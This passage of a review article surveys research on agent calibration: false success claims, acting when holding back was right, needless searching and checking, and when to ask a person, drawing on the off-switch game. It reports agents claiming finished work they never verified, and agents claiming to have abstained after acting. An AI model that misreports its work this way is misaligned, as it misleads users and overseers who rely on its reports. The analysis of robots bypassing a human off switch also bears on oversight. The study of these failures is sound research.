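Another mistake in the same study meets the standard more convincingly. In 228 stages, the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling, often because a function or other name was missing. The specification for the current stage contained 44.1% of the missing names, and earlier specifications contained another 30.5%. The agent already had these specifications, so checking its code against them would have taken little effort, and adding a missing name is usually simple.

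*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the value of another step. The researchers recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models and used hidden tests to score the patches the agents produced along the way. When an agent's own tests first passed, the patch still failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time, which might make stopping there seem premature. The agents had kept working past that point, so the researchers could see what the extra work achieved.

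In one set of 386 runs, stopping after the same patch had passed twice would have saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. Continuing was therefore worthwhile only if solving a task was worth more than about 23 times the cost of an average run. The loss from stopping is uncertain, and if it were 2 points, that threshold would fall to about 11 times. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping the first time a patch passed would have raised the success rate by 1.7 points.

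These figures apply to the work that agents chose to do next, which was mostly running more tests, writing new test scripts and cleaning up. A more reliable test or an answer from the user could be worth much more.

### Declaring success without checking

A false report of success can do more damage than a faulty submission alone, because it discourages the user from checking. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on their software with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In four of these, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The final version may have worked, but the agent could have run it, which would have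 supported the claim or exposed a fault.

Agents also mistake partial evidence for proof. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it examined (69.3%) overstated what the work had accomplished. In 56 of these, the agent inferred a further result from a completed step or a limited check. One agent reported that a program would start normally, although it had tested the program without its actual services.

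An agent's false report that it has finished a task may sound overconfident, but it doesn't show what the agent believed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a feature thoroughly. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, but when the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because a database column was missing. Trying the feature once would have exposed the problem. The study classified the cause of the agent's mistake as impossible to determine.

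The setting also affects how often agents falsely claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents did so in 45% to 48% of their failures in simulated customer service where only the agent could act. In a telecom setting where the customer could also act, the figure was 3%. The customer's involvement may have exposed problems before the agent could declare success. General overconfidence alone would not explain such a large difference.

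### Acting when it is right to hold back

Sometimes an agent should not carry out a task, or should wait until someone has resolved a problem. The AgentAbstain benchmark tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version of the task, while the other contains a single change that makes it right to refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user asks for a briefing on a policy document approved in 2024, but the official register gives the year as 2025.

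Liu and colleagues tested 17 of the strongest models available in early 2026. On average, they responded correctly to 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs.

Pairing matters because an agent can score well on one kind of task without distinguishing between the two. An agent that always acts gets every task right where acting is correct, and one that always refuses gets all the others right, but neither gets any pair right. An agent that chooses at random gets at most 25% of pairs right. Because the two versions in a pair differ in only one respect, comparing the results also shows whether the agent responded to that difference or was just better at one kind of task.

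On DoGBench, GPT-5.5 updated the documentation in 96.3% of the cases that needed it, more than any other agent. But it left the documentation alone in only 28.6% of the cases that needed no change, the worst result of any agent. A score based only on the cases that needed an update would have missed this.

The 59.1% average understates how often models avoided doing harm in AgentAbstain. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back, they took no critical action but never said they were declining, which counted as a failure. They acted in another 19.7%. The remaining failures, 2.6% of the runs, were cases where they acted and then claimed to have held back.

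In most of the failures, the agent already had evidence of the problem and did not need to search more. In 166 of the pairs, the user's request or the list of available tools showed the problem from the start. In the other 97, the agent had to use its tools to discover the problem, but in 74% of the failures on those tasks, it had already seen the problem in a tool's output. Another search might have helped in some of the remaining 26%, as it would have with the cancelled flight.

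Liu and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, and some of their results are hard to explain by confidence alone. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. An agent that weighed its confidence against the possible damage should have been more careful with tasks that would have changed something.

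Training may explain part of the pattern. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more reliably, while newer versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek became better at carrying out tasks but worse at holding back. Models were also slightly less likely to hold back correctly on one task in a pair if they had completed the other, so a model does not learn when to stop just by becoming more capable.

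## Stalling: searching and checking past the point of use

Agents also make the opposite mistake and stall, continuing to search, check or ask when the next step is worth less than the time and resources it uses. An underconfident agent can stall because it overestimates the chance that another check will catch an error.

However, an agent that only underestimates its answer rarely stalls for long. Suppose it gives its patch a 73% chance of working when the true figure is 97%, and it ships once its confidence is above 95%. If each passing test multiplies the odds that the patch works by 4.4, the agent's confidence rises to 92% after one pass and 98% after two, so it ships after two unnecessary tests. To run twenty, it would also have to give each pass too little weight, so that its confidence hardly rose.

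### Other causes that look the same

Four other causes can produce the same pattern of needless steps. An agent may ignore the resources each step uses. It may judge its current answer accurately but overestimate how much the next search will help. It may have no good answer and no rule for giving up, in which case its low confidence is accurate. Or its training may have rewarded only correct final answers, so that extra steps sometimes helped and were never penalized. Such training can also cause an agent to ignore the resources it uses.

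| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Underconfidence in the answer | Confidence is below the actual success rate, and checking falls when confidence rises |
| Ignoring costs | Effort stays the same when the price of a step rises |
| Overrating the next search | The agent predicts gains from further steps that do not arrive |
| No rule for giving up | The longest runs are those without a good answer, and they end only at a limit |
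| Reward for the final answer only | Needless steps increase during training and decrease when the reward charges for them |

Raising the penalty for each step can't by itself show that an agent is underconfident, because an agent that overestimates the value of the next search should also stop sooner when the penalty rises. It can show that an agent ignores penalties. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) told three small models that each tool call carried a penalty of one twentieth of the value of a right answer, but the models still tended to answer only at the deadline. A test for underconfidence would have to change the agent's confidence in its answer, keep the evidence and penalties the same, and count the steps that follow.

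### Searching for answers that may not exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup, had no definite answer, and the models should have declined to answer them. Adding a search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from 54.7% to 47.7%.

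Xie and colleagues measure excess search by adding up the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for every search, then dividing the total by the number of correct responses. Search doubled this figure, from 382 to 765. A higher average doesn't prove that the searches were wasted, because the additional correct answers may have been worth the extra computation.

Rising costs without rising accuracy are better evidence of stalling. As researchers raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches. Its costs kept rising, and it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions. Setting the same model to reason harder nearly tripled the cost per correct response, while its overall accuracy slipped from 60.4% to 60.0%. Some of the added cost came from longer reasoning rather than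 more searches.

The models seem to have stalled partly because they lacked a rule for giving up. When Xie and colleagues told six of them that declining was acceptable, correct refusals rose by 10 percentage points and the cost per correct response fell by 24%, though accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Underconfidence could still be a cause, since an underconfident agent would also decline more often once allowed to.

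*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracked six open models as they worked on 830 difficult research questions. The models searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which human annotators had marked the relevant ones. In between 77% and 94% of search rounds, the models found no new evidence. Runs that ended in a wrong answer or no answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the agent had found its last useful document.

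Much of this waste is clear only in hindsight. A search may be worth making even if it has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the decisive document. In 48% to 64% of the failed runs, the agent never found a document that contained enough to answer the question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call the long final stretch of failed runs "rational continuation under failed retrieval", because the agent kept searching for an answer it didn't have. They estimate that a limit of 20 search rounds would preserve 86% to 92% of each model's correct answers. Whether the rest justify the extra searching depends on the resources it uses.

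Agents also kept searching after they had found what they needed. After a run retrieved its first sufficient document, 58% to 74% of later rounds added nothing. Some of those rounds may have been reasonable attempts to confirm the answer, but continuing could also be harmful. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the six models, ended 38% of its runs with no answer, nearly always because it ran out of room for more text. In many of those runs, it had already retrieved a sufficient document.

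Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not record confidence, but the web-research agents that Li and colleagues tested were far too confident halfway through their runs. Such overconfidence can cause stalling, because an agent that overestimates its chance of eventually finding an answer has a reason to keep looking.

### When an agent misjudges its own search results

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that some needless browsing happens because agents misjudge their own queries. They collected 245 sets of search results that three annotators agreed were irrelevant, so the right response was to try a new query. The conversation showed the model making the search itself in one condition and presented the same results as information from outside in the other. Almost all the models were about 15% to 30% better at rejecting the results when the search was not presented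 as their own.

The models had not yet reached an answer, so doubt about one can't explain this difference. They overrated the next page because their own query had led to it. Zhang and colleagues then built an agent with two separate modules. One filters search results without seeing the agent's earlier steps, and the other checks the reasoning behind the final answer. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the new agent used 33% fewer tokens than the system it was based on, and accuracy on a set of assistant tasks rose from 55% to 62%. Removing only the filter lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or four questions out of 165, so most of the improvement can't be credited to the filter.

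The evidence that training can cause stalling is more direct. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward only for correct answers. By step 50 of training, it searched in nearly every run, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. Yet by step 300, it could answer 24% of the questions without searching. A flat penalty for every search made the agent skip searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed.

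### Repeated checks in coding and experiments

Coding agents often keep working long after they have a working patch. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step and later ran hidden tests on each version. In successful runs, models typically took between a third and 60% of their steps after the patch first worked. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a working patch by step 9 and continued for another 10 steps. Roughly half or more of the extra steps were checks. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a working patch, the agent later broke it and ended with a failing patch.

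These figures overstate the waste because they describe runs in which the checks turned out to be unnecessary. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, solved 44% of the tasks in one set. Its first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever produced a working patch, but in only about 36% of all the tasks. An agent that couldn't see the hidden tests therefore had good reason to check its first edit.

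Repeating the same test on unchanged code is harder to justify. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such repeats in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, though they made up at most 5.4% of the cost. In one run, Claude Code ran a test eight times without changing the patch and kept getting the same module error. Hu and colleagues attribute the repeats to unfamiliar test setups, lost or truncated output, and long stretches of reasoning that led to no change in the code. An agent may therefore seem to doubt its patch when it can't get the test to run.

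Instructions can also cause needless checks. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that prompts stressing certainty led to 1.75 more tool calls after the agent had succeeded, and that the number rose in all six models. In the most extreme case, an agent ran a passing set of tests six more times. Such a prompt may raise the confidence an agent requires before it stops, without making the agent less confident.

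Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, compared several explanations for repeated checking. They gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. Each measurement could test a new candidate or retest an earlier one. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements on retests. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%, and they chose worse candidates because they had tried so few.

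Noise justifies some repeats, so the researchers also ran a separate one-round test in which they told the models that every reading was exact. The three models still used 24% to 56% of their measurements for repeats, which could give them no new information. Noise raised these shares by 38 to 50 percentage points, so uncertainty about the readings also mattered.

In the main experiment, giving the models a running summary of their readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, while giving them a list of ten untried candidates cut it by 18 to 31 points. So the models were repeating measurements partly because they had run short of new candidates. The budget was fixed, so stopping early would have saved nothing, but the repeats did harm by taking the place of other measurements. Not every model had this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated only 14% of its measurements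 and usually chose a candidate it had measured once.

### How surplus information lowers accuracy

Good's theorem implies that free information cannot lower the expected payoff of an ideal Bayesian agent. If a document is equally likely to turn up whichever answer is right, reading it does not change the agent's beliefs. Language models lack this guarantee, because any passage in the input can affect the output. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) warn in *CaRT* that extra text may lead a model to rely on spurious information.

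Suppose an agent's answer has a 90% chance of being right, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then reads five irrelevant pages that mention a rival answer, and treats each page as doubling the odds in the rival's favour. The odds for its own answer fall to 9 to 32, or about 22%. The agent switches to the rival, which still has at most a 10% chance of being right.

Search results can also mislead because web pages mostly record what is known and seldom point out that a question has no answer. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was unanswerable. The models declined to answer at most 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, but at least 89% of the time when every document suggested there was none. An ideal Bayesian would allow for how rarely web pages say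 that a question has no answer.

More reasoning can do similar damage without any new documents. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a model that correctly counted 220 possibilities in a mathematics problem. When allowed to think longer, it decided it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. The model explicitly abandoned the right answer in 54 of 80 sampled cases where its answer went from right to wrong with more reasoning. The sample leaves out wrong answers that further reasoning corrected, so it doesn't show that longer reasoning did harm on balance.

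Extra text doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant documents directly instead of having it search, it answered 87.4% of the questions correctly with only the documents sufficient for an answer, and 87.5% with other, merely relevant documents added. Useful evidence, meanwhile, may not improve accuracy. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents that opened more evidence against a mistaken answer were not necessarily more accurate.

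### Five checks before an irreversible action

Suppose an agent has the right answer but checks it five times before permanently deleting some records. Is it stalling? Say deleting the right records is worth 1, deleting the wrong ones is worth −20, and doing nothing is worth 0. Before checking, the agent correctly believes it has a 90% chance of being right. Each check subtracts 0.05, finds half of the remaining errors, and never rejects a right answer.

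If the checks are independent, five is the best number, with an expected payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for either four or six. All five would seem wasteful only to someone who already knew that the answer was right, which the agent didn't. If the agent could undo a mistaken deletion at a loss of only 0.5, even the first check would lower the expected payoff.

An underconfident agent that put its chance of being right at 60% would plan eight checks, three too many, and its true expected payoff would fall to 0.52. The extra checks are stalling, but an observer who saw only the eight checks could not tell whether the agent was underconfident or was treating a mistake as more damaging than it was.

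The five checks could also be the same test run five times, in which case the repeats would miss any error the first run missed. An agent that deleted the records after all five runs passed would have an expected payoff of −0.34, worse than doing nothing. This agent checks too much and still acts too soon because it treats repeated results as new evidence.

### How much stalling comes from underconfidence

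Researchers have traced very little stalling to underconfidence. None of these studies of search and coding agents changed an agent's confidence in its answer and then counted how often it checked. The strongest causal evidence is for other influences, such as the training reward, the wording of the prompt and the supply of new candidates.

A few results suggest that underconfidence contributes to stalling. Kaddour and colleagues use the term "cold feet" for the decline in confidence that left Claude Opus 4.5 slightly underconfident late in its coding runs, but the agent doing the coding never saw the confidence estimates. The GPT models that Cuadron and Gupta tested often rejected correct code, yet they still submitted faulty work of their own. The model that abandoned its count of 220 is the closest example of underconfidence causing stalling, but it was solving a problem without tools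 and may have reconsidered out of habit.

Research on "overthinking" is only partly relevant, because the term covers several behaviours. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scores agents on how much they rely on their own reasoning instead of interacting with their environment. It gives its highest scores both to agents that plan endlessly and to agents that end a task early out of overconfidence.

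The method that Kumaran and colleagues used on multiple-choice questions could directly test whether underconfidence causes stalling. Researchers could let a coding agent finish a patch, raise or lower its confidence by intervening inside the model, and count the checks it runs before submitting. If higher confidence led to fewer checks and the success rate barely fell, underconfidence would explain at least some of the stalling. Repeating the test at several prices per check would show whether the agent also took cost into account.

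## When to consult a person

A person can often quickly answer a question that no search or test can settle, such as which of two behaviours a user wants. But asking takes the person's time and delays the work, and the answer may be wrong. As with other checks, an overconfident agent usually undervalues the answer and asks too rarely.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice of whether to consult a person as a game. A robot works for a person who can switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, announce the action and wait for the person to decide, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Only the person knows U. A person who always decides correctly allows the action if U is positive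 and switches the robot off if U is negative.

The reasoning behind Good's theorem also shows that waiting for such a person never lowers the expected value, and that it raises the expected value whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an agent plans to merge duplicate records in a customer database. Its belief about the value of the merge is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 1. If it couldn't ask, it would go ahead. Asking allows the person to stop the merge in the 31% of cases where it would do harm, which saves on average

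σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Here that is 0.352 − 0.154 = 0.198. If the question costs 0.1, the agent should ask.

The table compares this agent with two that are more confident about the same merge.

| Agent's belief about the merge | Chance of harm, by that belief | Calculated value of asking | Asks at a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
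| mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 31% | 0.198 | yes |
| mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 16% | 0.042 | no |
| mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 16% | 0.083 | no |

If the beliefs in the first row are correct, the agent in the second row has the right average but is too sure of it, while the agent in the third row overestimates the average. Each loses 0.098 per decision by not asking. Both put the chance of harm at 16%, but the third agent values the question twice as highly because it expects a harmful merge to do more damage. An agent that makes the reverse mistake, believing the standard deviation is 1 when it is really 0.5, loses less. It spends 0.1 on a question worth 0.042, a loss of 0.058.

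As σ approaches zero, so does the value of asking, and even a tiny penalty for asking then stops the agent from consulting anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty, by contrast, defers so often that it is of little use.

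### When the person makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, regardless of the stakes, the question in the first row is worth 0.198 − 0.896e, because each mistake either lets a harmful merge through or blocks a good one. When the person is wrong 10% of the time, the question is worth 0.108, just above the penalty for asking. When the person is wrong more than 22% of the time, the agent does better alone even if there is no penalty. The agent with a standard deviation of 0.5 calculates the question's value as 0.042 − 0.583e, so even with no penalty it would not ask anyone who is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

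People probably make most of their mistakes when little depends on the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 0.25, the person is wrong about half the time when U is close to 0 but only 2% of the time when U is 1 or −1. This person misjudges 11.5% of merges of the kind in the first row, and asking is still worth 0.166. If the same 11.5% error rate applied equally to small and large decisions, asking would be worth only 0.094, too little to justify asking. An agent therefore needs to know how often a person makes mistakes and how much depends on the decisions they get wrong.

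Overconfidence can also make an agent misjudge a person's veto. If an agent is 99% sure that a merge is good and the person is wrong 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that a veto is a mistake. If the agent had correctly put the chance of a good merge at 70%, that probability would be 21%.

Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, a robot that is certain of an action's value should defer only to a person who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the person first communicates a preference, the robot must have some uncertainty before it will defer to a fallible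 person.

### Clarify or commit

In the game, the agent starts with a belief about the action's value. An agent that talks to users has to construct its beliefs from the conversation. Dong and colleagues give a procedure for this. At each turn, the agent:

1. gives a probability to each thing the user might want;
2. writes a few closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions;
3. predicts how the user would answer each question under each possibility, and combines the predictions into a probability for each answer;
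4. adds each possible answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again;
5. calculates each question's value of information from these estimates and subtracts the cost of asking it;
6. asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

In the fourth step, the model generates new probabilities from the longer conversation instead of applying Bayes' rule, so they may be inconsistent with the old ones. The model will overvalue questions if its probabilities change too much, and undervalue them if they barely change.

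Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent guessed which of 100 animals another player had in mind, and diagnosed which of 15 diseases a patient had, using real conversations between doctors and patients. It also chose one of three flights for a user after seeing the user's five earlier choices, and shopped online for users whose requests left out details such as size or colour. A correct guess of the animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, so the method should have made the agent more careful about the diagnosis.

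Two cases, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question, show how this worked. After eight questions about the animal, the agent was only 55% confident in the correct answer, alpaca. But one more question would rarely have changed its guess and was worth only 0.05, so it stopped. After nine questions to the patient, the agent was 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome. Another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued and correctly diagnosed constipation after 13 questions. An agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions about the animal and given the patient the wrong diagnosis.

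The method also led to fewer questions on the flight task, where GPT-4.1 asked an average of 1.5 and chose flights as good as when it always asked four.

The next table shows how Gemini performed on the two guessing tasks as the penalty for asking questions increased. The scores are net of this penalty, and Dong and colleagues chose the best alternative at each penalty level by trying many settings.

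| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

No single confidence threshold worked at every cost, as the theory predicts. But the new method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 it did worse than asking no questions. An agent that looks one question ahead with accurate beliefs never overestimates a question's value, so inaccuracies in Gemini's beliefs probably caused the poor results. Both models were reasonably well calibrated about animals but less so about diseases. Dong and colleagues could check only how often the model's top guess was right, not whether the rest of its probabilities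 were accurate.

### Acting first and accepting a correction

In the method of Dong and colleagues, the conversation ends when the agent acts. In practice, a user who gets the wrong thing often explains what was wrong, so an agent can also gather information by acting.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a user wants version A of a chart, and the right chart is worth 1. Asking always reveals what the user wants but reduces that value by 0.1, to 0.9. If the agent has only one attempt, it should ask, because drawing version A immediately is worth 0.7 on average. If the user can correct a wrong chart, which also reduces its value by 0.1, the agent should draw version A first, because that is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 on average. The user then has to explain only in the 30% of cases where the agent is wrong. But if a wrong first attempt does lasting damage, asking is better once that damage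 exceeds about 0.23.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking the user a question with the value of acting, and accounts for the user's chance to correct the agent afterward. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, predicts how a user with each intention would reply, revises the weights and drafts the answer it would give next. A separate prompt scores that answer against each possible intention. The value of asking is the average score minus a penalty for long messages the user would have to read or write. The value of acting is the score of the best current answer, plus the expected value of a second attempt if the user can respond.

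In the question-answering tests, REVOIR saves computation by estimating the chance that the user will correct the agent as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intention. An overconfident agent will therefore underestimate both how useful a question would be and how likely the user is to correct it.

In tests on ambiguous factual questions, a small Llama model using REVOIR asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When a simulated user could correct its answers, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. Its answers also scored slightly higher (0.57 compared with 0.55). A method that asked questions until it was sure enough of the user's meaning asked 3.9 when its first answer was final and 9.9 when the user could correct it, and it still needed two corrections. An ordinary agent with the same Llama model scored almost as well as REVOIR but needed 5.1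 questions and corrections in total, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

The gain in quality was larger on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points. That agent had more answers, so part of REVOIR's advantage must come from using answers better rather than from stopping at the right time. REVOIR also had descriptions of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52% of the preferences, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh as many questions.

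Ordinary reasoning agents did not make this trade-off well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, it asked fewer questions, and hardly any above the "low" setting. Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The agent seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

But asking less can be sensible. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when users could correct it, as the chart example suggests it might. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered several versions of a question at once instead of asking which one the user meant. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four productions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise length, though, and the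 user had to find the right actor in the list. An agent can cover every interpretation only when its output is text, not when it has to take an action such as booking a flight.

### Agents that could ask but don't

The strongest evidence that agents ask too little comes from *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test in which asking had almost no downside. Its 210 questions give clues that fit both an obscure right answer and a famous wrong one. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. That sounds like baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game in which players launch a puck with a long, whip-like rod. In each of ten rounds, the agent could search the web, ask a yes-or-no question of a simulated user who knew the missing details, or give its answer.

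GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 13.7% of its answers right. When the models had all the details from the start, GPT-5 got 67.9% right and OpenAI's o3 got 71.5%. GPT-5 asked only one or two questions per task, and its calibration error implies an average confidence of roughly 82% in its answers.

On 50 of the tasks, Deng and colleagues then forced agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 40% when it had to ask at least eight, compared with at most 20% when it could choose how many to ask. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 5 had little effect, with GPT-5 asking 1.9 questions instead of 1.1. Unlike most studies of premature action, this experiment shows how much the skipped step would have helped.

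Access to search made the problem worse. GPT-5 got 25.2% right when it could only ask or answer, nearly twice as many as when it could also search. Without search, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 15.7%, and none of the eight models in this comparison did worse. Agents couldn't identify the right answer by searching until they knew the missing details, but they seem to have searched instead of asking questions that could have identified it.

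Overconfidence doesn't explain every failure. In 70.5% of GPT-5's failures, the agent answered after asking little or nothing. This happened in at most 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, while in 87.8% it had gathered information but still chose the wrong candidate. GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its rounds and got 7.1% right. When forced to ask, it asked the user more than ten questions and did no better.

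The gap between asking and not asking would be smaller in ordinary use, because Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that models could answer reliably without help. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask more. But the instructions already warned the agents that their first understanding was probably incomplete, so a simple reminder to gather more information is unlikely to solve the problem.

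### Asking well and using the answers

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Battleship to study why some agents gain so little from asking questions. A captain has up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions to find ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. A partner who can see the ships answers the questions.

The researchers built a captain that uses a large sample of possible boards to decide whether to ask a question or shoot. It finds the square most likely to contain a ship, then calculates how likely a hit would be, on average, after the most informative question it can find. It asks the question only when 95% of that average is greater than the current chance of a hit. Suppose the best square now has a 50% chance. If a question would raise the chance to an average of 60%, the captain asks, because 0.95 × 60% is 57%. If the question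 would raise it only to 52%, the captain shoots, because 0.95 × 52% is 49.4%.

The captain also assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. After a "yes", it gives each board that fits the answer a weight of 0.9 and each board that doesn't a weight of 0.1, so one mistaken answer can't eliminate the true board. Under this assumption, a perfectly chosen question gives 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the captain needs more questions to be equally sure. Human partners in the study answered correctly 92.5% of the time.

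Human captains and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, a weaker open model, asked 14 or 15, and Llama asked most of them at the start. The answers to 18.5% of Llama's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could reveal nothing new. Choosing the most informative of several candidate questions almost eliminated such questions, but it raised the two models' targeting scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

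The weaker models improved much more when the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask. Llama's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and its win rate against human players rose from 8% to 82%. These models had been unable to turn answers into good shots, so questions were less useful to them than to a player with that ability. An agent will ask too often if it calculates the value of asking as if it will use the answer perfectly.

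Because Battleship has exact rules, the program can generate every kind of board that is still possible. An agent that edits a company's accounts can't list the possibilities this way and has to rely on a language model to propose them.

### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

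Claude Code most often stopped its own work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain passwords or other access (12%), or get approval before acting (11%). A separate model call classified these reasons. Some stops don't reflect doubt, since an agent without a password has to ask for it however confident it is.

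These figures suggest that the agent responds to difficulty, but they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some questions may have been unnecessary and that a planning feature in the product may have prompted others. The agent also seems to have asked too little sometimes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Some of those interruptions probably replaced a question the agent should have asked, though a user may also have noticed something the agent had no reason to ask about.

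### When too many questions wear people down

If an agent asks questions too often, people may stop reading them. Someone who has approved 30 harmless requests may approve the next without looking, in which case asking provides no protection.

In the merge example, suppose the person approves a share r of requests unread and judges the rest perfectly. Asking is then worth (1 − r) × 0.198, which falls below the cost of 0.1 when the person skips about half the requests. Careless approvals take less time, so the cost would also fall somewhat, but they can do harm. A considered approval should raise the expected value of the merge from 0.5 to 1.0, while an unread one leaves it at 0.5, so an agent that can't tell the two apart becomes overconfident by asking.

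Each question can also make the person less attentive to later ones, and evaluating questions one at a time leaves this out. Suppose an agent plans 20 merges a day, ten with a standard deviation of 1 and ten with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each question subtracts only 0.02 from the gain. Every question is worth more than that on its own. If the person reads every request, asking about the ten more uncertain merges gains 1.78 a day, and asking about all 20 gains 1.99. But if the longer list leads the person to approve even 10% of the requests unread, the gain from asking about all 20 falls to about 1.76, which is less than the gain from asking about only the ten more uncertain merges.

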